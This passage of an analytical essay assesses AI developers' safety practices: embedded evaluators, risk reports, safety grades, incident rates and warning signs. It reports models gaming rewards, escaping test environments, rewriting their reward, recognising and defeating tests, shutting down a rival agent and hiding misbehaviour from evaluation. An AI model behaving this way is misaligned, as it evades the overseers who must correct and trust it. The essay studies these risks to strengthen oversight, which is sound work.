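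That margin is tiny. If pacing gives a survival chance of 19 percent instead of 20 when rivals race on, the two options' averages are level. If it gives only 5 percent, the average for pacing drops to 54.4 percent, and full speed has a clearly higher average. Pacing would still have the smaller maximum regret, 20 points against 34, so the two methods would give different answers.

With the original survival chances and a 50 percent probability that the risk is low, pacing is better whenever the probability that time helps is above 9 percent. If the survival chance with pacing in the last situation is 5 percent instead, that threshold rises to 20 percent. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether extra time makes AI safer and on how much worse things get if rivals use that time to overtake. The exact loss from pacing in a low-risk world matters less, since raising it from 2 points to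 5 moves the original 9 percent threshold only to 13 percent.

A developer should write down and date these estimates before it decides. Otherwise, managers who were lucky will remember having been right. The outcome will be a poor guide to whether the decision was sound, because even where time helps, pacing fails 41 times in 100 in this example and full speed succeeds 25 times in 100.

### Outsiders inside the companies

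The most direct way to learn whether a company follows its own policy is to let outsiders watch it work. In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. According to The Indian Express, they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company did what it claimed.

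Anthropic has given much of this to one organisation. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators get less; for example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

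These terms are far better than the summer's. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, and both had an escort on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR had two of its own staff and one from Redwood on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

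On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. The table summarises them as Zvi describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
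| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed. A broader test of monitoring still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

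Zvi thinks OpenAI chose good partners but has not kept Altman's promise to match Anthropic. The four evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and aren't assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but the terms support their main point. METR had asked to investigate internal incidents, but OpenAI gave it one training run.

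Who chooses what to evaluate matters more than how many evaluators there are. Suppose that 5 percent of a company's training runs break its safety policy. Evaluators who pick 20 runs at random have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the company picks the runs, it can reduce that chance to zero.

Another problem is whether the evaluators are independent. Before the METR arrangement, Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems a minimum requirement, since a firm that also sells Anthropic's products has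 a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

The companies do have some reason to worry about secrets, though. METR's *Updates* page discloses that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The page also suggests that scrutiny is uneven, since it lists eight reviews or tests of particular developers' models and systems in 2026, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. A company that refuses outside reviewers may attract less criticism than one that admits them.

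### Risk reports and safety cases

A risk report gives outsiders a company's own account of the dangers its models pose, but outside reviewers don't always accept that account. Anthropic published its second risk report in August, covering February to July. In its February report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low.

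METR agreed with more of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if the company notices it early. METR published this view on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model.

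The August report's section on misalignment got a lighter review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. On these terms, reviewers can find flaws in the report's arguments but can't discover facts that the company left out or never knew.

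The report contains facts that embarrass Anthropic, which is a good reason to take it seriously. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use). A company can also easily have a sound monitoring policy and still not monitor everything. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi discusses the disclosure that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

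Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment as eight claims, much like a safety case. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have serious hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, knowledge of how it trained these models, and tests of them.

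This layout lets a critic attack one claim at a time, but several claims may fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has three protections that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if the model has a 5 percent chance of recognising tests well enough to defeat all three, the combined risk is at least 5 percent, or fifty times as high. Anthropic names unnoticed test awareness as a limitation of its argument. Such awareness could undermine both the tests of current models and the lessons from earlier models, which the company also tested.

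Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI that depend on one another in a similar way: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If the last claim is false, the absence of known attempts proves little. A safety case should therefore identify the claims that all the others depend on, and evaluators should focus most of their effort on those claims.

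### What a safety grade measures

Many people will look at a rating before they read a 186-page report. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. For the July edition, seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas. They worked from public material and the companies' survey answers, chose their own weights, and judged the companies against absolute standards. The institute then averaged their grades.

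| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
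| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The grades are most useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise. They are much less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because existential safety is only one of six areas. Anthropic's six area grades have an unweighted average of 2.55 on the index's grading scale. If its existential safety grade fell from D+ to F, the average would be 2.33, still a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

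The experts also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so their grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack or the pauses that followed. They did take into account the weakened promises to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

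The recommendations to each company may be more useful than the letters. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and it can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. Each company's board can settle its issue in one meeting, and outsiders can check whether it has.

### The test of costly action

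A sacrifice is usually better evidence of a company's priorities than promises and reports, which are easy to produce. An observer should ask what the company gave up, whether it had a real choice, and whether outsiders can check. Choice matters because a sacrifice is informative only if a company with other priorities would have been less likely to make it.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to put safety or revenue first. Suppose also that a safety-first company would have a 60 percent chance of delaying a certain model, and a revenue-first company a 30 percent chance. If the company delays the model, the observer should raise the estimated probability that it puts safety first from 50 to 67 percent. If a security flaw would have given either kind of company a 90 percent chance of delaying, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

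In the autumn, Amodei and one of his critics, Nathan Calvin, each made a list of Anthropic's actions. Zvi reproduces both in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's list includes holding back Mythos, aggressively filtering biological questions, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US Department of War. Calvin's includes deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on automating AI research, the end of the promise to pause, and a letter to Congress, later partly withdrawn, that blamed the break-ins on misconfiguration rather than on the model's goals.

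Zvi accepts that Amodei's choices had serious downsides, but thinks Amodei had to make several of them, sometimes for reasons the public can't see. Counting the entries on each list would not settle the argument, because some are stronger evidence than others. Any fast-growing AI company would buy a lot of compute, so Anthropic's compute deals reveal little about it. Its decision to drop the promise to pause reveals more, because it could have kept that promise.

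Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model does fairly well on this test, since the company gave up time in a close race and reassigned many of its technical staff. The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because Anthropic can still use the extra weeks to prepare the new run.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic had a choice. Amodei says no incident forced the delay, but the company was preparing to sell shares and asking Congress for a law, so it had other reasons to appear careful. Outsiders also can't rule out that it started late for an ordinary technical reason.

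This delay is easier to check than most. Anthropic mentioned it in its stock market filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, and METR's staff inside the company are well placed to see whether the run has begun. They could help most by finding out whether the run would otherwise have been ready in November. If not, Anthropic gave up much less than it claims.

### Whether the risk has fallen

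A company can make a real sacrifice without reducing the danger. Since nobody can count catastrophes, researchers have to look for warning signs, and the obvious candidate is the number of serious incidents.

Anthropic's searches show how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are included. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins that it disclosed that month. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the second, counting all four cases, gives one per 120 million. Neither is a useful incident rate, because the first search covered tests where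 Claude might have reached the internet and the second covered almost everything.

The wider search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. This is probably the only practical way to read so many. But a model that tends to excuse a certain kind of behaviour may also overlook it when reviewing another model's work.

Better detection can make a company look worse while it gets safer. If the true number of incidents falls from 20 to 10 a year but the share the company finds rises from 20 to 60 percent, the reported number rises from four to six. Interpreting incident figures therefore requires an estimate of how many incidents the company misses. The company can get one by planting known violations and counting how many its monitors catch, or by letting outsiders try to evade the monitors, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

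Results on safety tests have the opposite weakness, because they can improve while the danger stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This response was sensible, but the failures showed that the earlier test results had been too favourable.

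Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. In the earlier example, the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, and a model that passes has a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only 40 percent of them, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 7.7 percent. A new model might therefore score better than its predecessor only because it is better at noticing tests. Developers should publish a model's score together with how often it recognised the test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary internal use.

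Even an honest score may measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the benchmarks correlate highly with both general capability and training compute. A company could then train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise, and present a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

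Suppose, for example, that the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is 0.9. Capability then accounts for 81 percent (0.9 squared) of the variation in models' benchmark scores, which leaves 19 percent for everything else, including safety work. Suppose also that a ten-point gain in capability usually brings eight points on the benchmark. If a new model gains ten points in capability and nine on the benchmark, its developer can credit at most one of those nine points to its safety research.

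A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a more capable model may really make fewer harmful mistakes. But that improvement would have come without any safety-first policy, so it doesn't show that the policy worked. *Safetywashing* recommends measuring safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general capability. The analysis is from 2024, before agents could do long tasks, so developers should repeat it for the benchmarks they use now.

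Anthropic has produced a better kind of evidence with its work on reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing the task. In April 2026 the company stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to review them. It found loopholes, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10 percent, ITmedia reports in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where reward hacking was possible or had occurred. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack internal and external systems, and rewrite its own reward. The same model had behaved less dangerously before that training.

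Because the experiment compares the same model with and without the fault, its result can't be due to greater capability. Anthropic can track the share of faulty training environments over time, and the result is a reason to think that lowering this share makes models safer. However, the 80 environments involved much more exposure to the fault than a model would normally get. Anthropic also says that reward hacking is not the only cause of misalignment, so reducing it could leave the other causes untouched.

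### Signs that a developer should change course

The time it takes to find serious faults is probably the most useful warning sign, because a developer can measure it now. Anthropic's classifier gap went unnoticed for eleven months, and its January break-in came to light in August. In the AI Futures Project's example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. At that pace, a developer that needs eleven months to find a fault would discover many of its mistakes only after it had trained far more dangerous models. If detection time is not shrinking at least as fast as capabilities grow, the developer should slow down and invest in monitoring.

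Another warning sign is a test that every new model passes or reaches the maximum score on. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The company kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with less confidence. When a test can no longer show that a model is below a danger threshold, the cautious course is to treat the model as having crossed it until a better test exists.

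A developer should also respond when its own risk estimate rises. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent in an experiment and concealed some of its bad behaviour from evaluation. A one-step rise need not stop development. But if the rating rises again with the next model even though safety work has expanded, the research is probably not keeping up, and the developer should lower its estimate of what extra time achieves.

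That estimate strongly affects the choice between pacing and speed. If the methods that made one model safer fail on the next, a short delay does little good, and the developer needs either a much longer delay or a different line of research. Such failures don't clearly favor going faster, because they also make full speed more dangerous.

The developer may also need to change its strategy in response to rivals. If they use its delay to pull ahead with weaker safeguards, the world may be close to the case in which the chance of survival with pacing falls from 20 to 5 percent. The developer should then save its remaining lead for the most dangerous step and put more effort into securing a binding rule for everyone. It should first check that rivals really are gaining, because people who dislike the delay will say they are whether or not it is true.

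Resignations can also be a warning sign. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's safety culture, as Zvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. One resignation may reflect a personal disagreement, but if several people who know the evidence leave for the same reason, or if evaluators lose access, the board should ask outsiders to investigate before it approves another large training run.

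Good results should count too, or the policy will become the permanent halt its critics fear. A developer would have a case for moving faster if its safety methods kept working across several generations of models, if it found planted faults within days, and if evaluators who chose their own targets reported no serious surprises. It should set numerical thresholds for these conditions before it sees the results. The *AI Safety Index* criticizes the "moving goalpost" in companies' promises to pause, and a developer that set its conditions for speeding up only after seeing good results would invite the same criticism.
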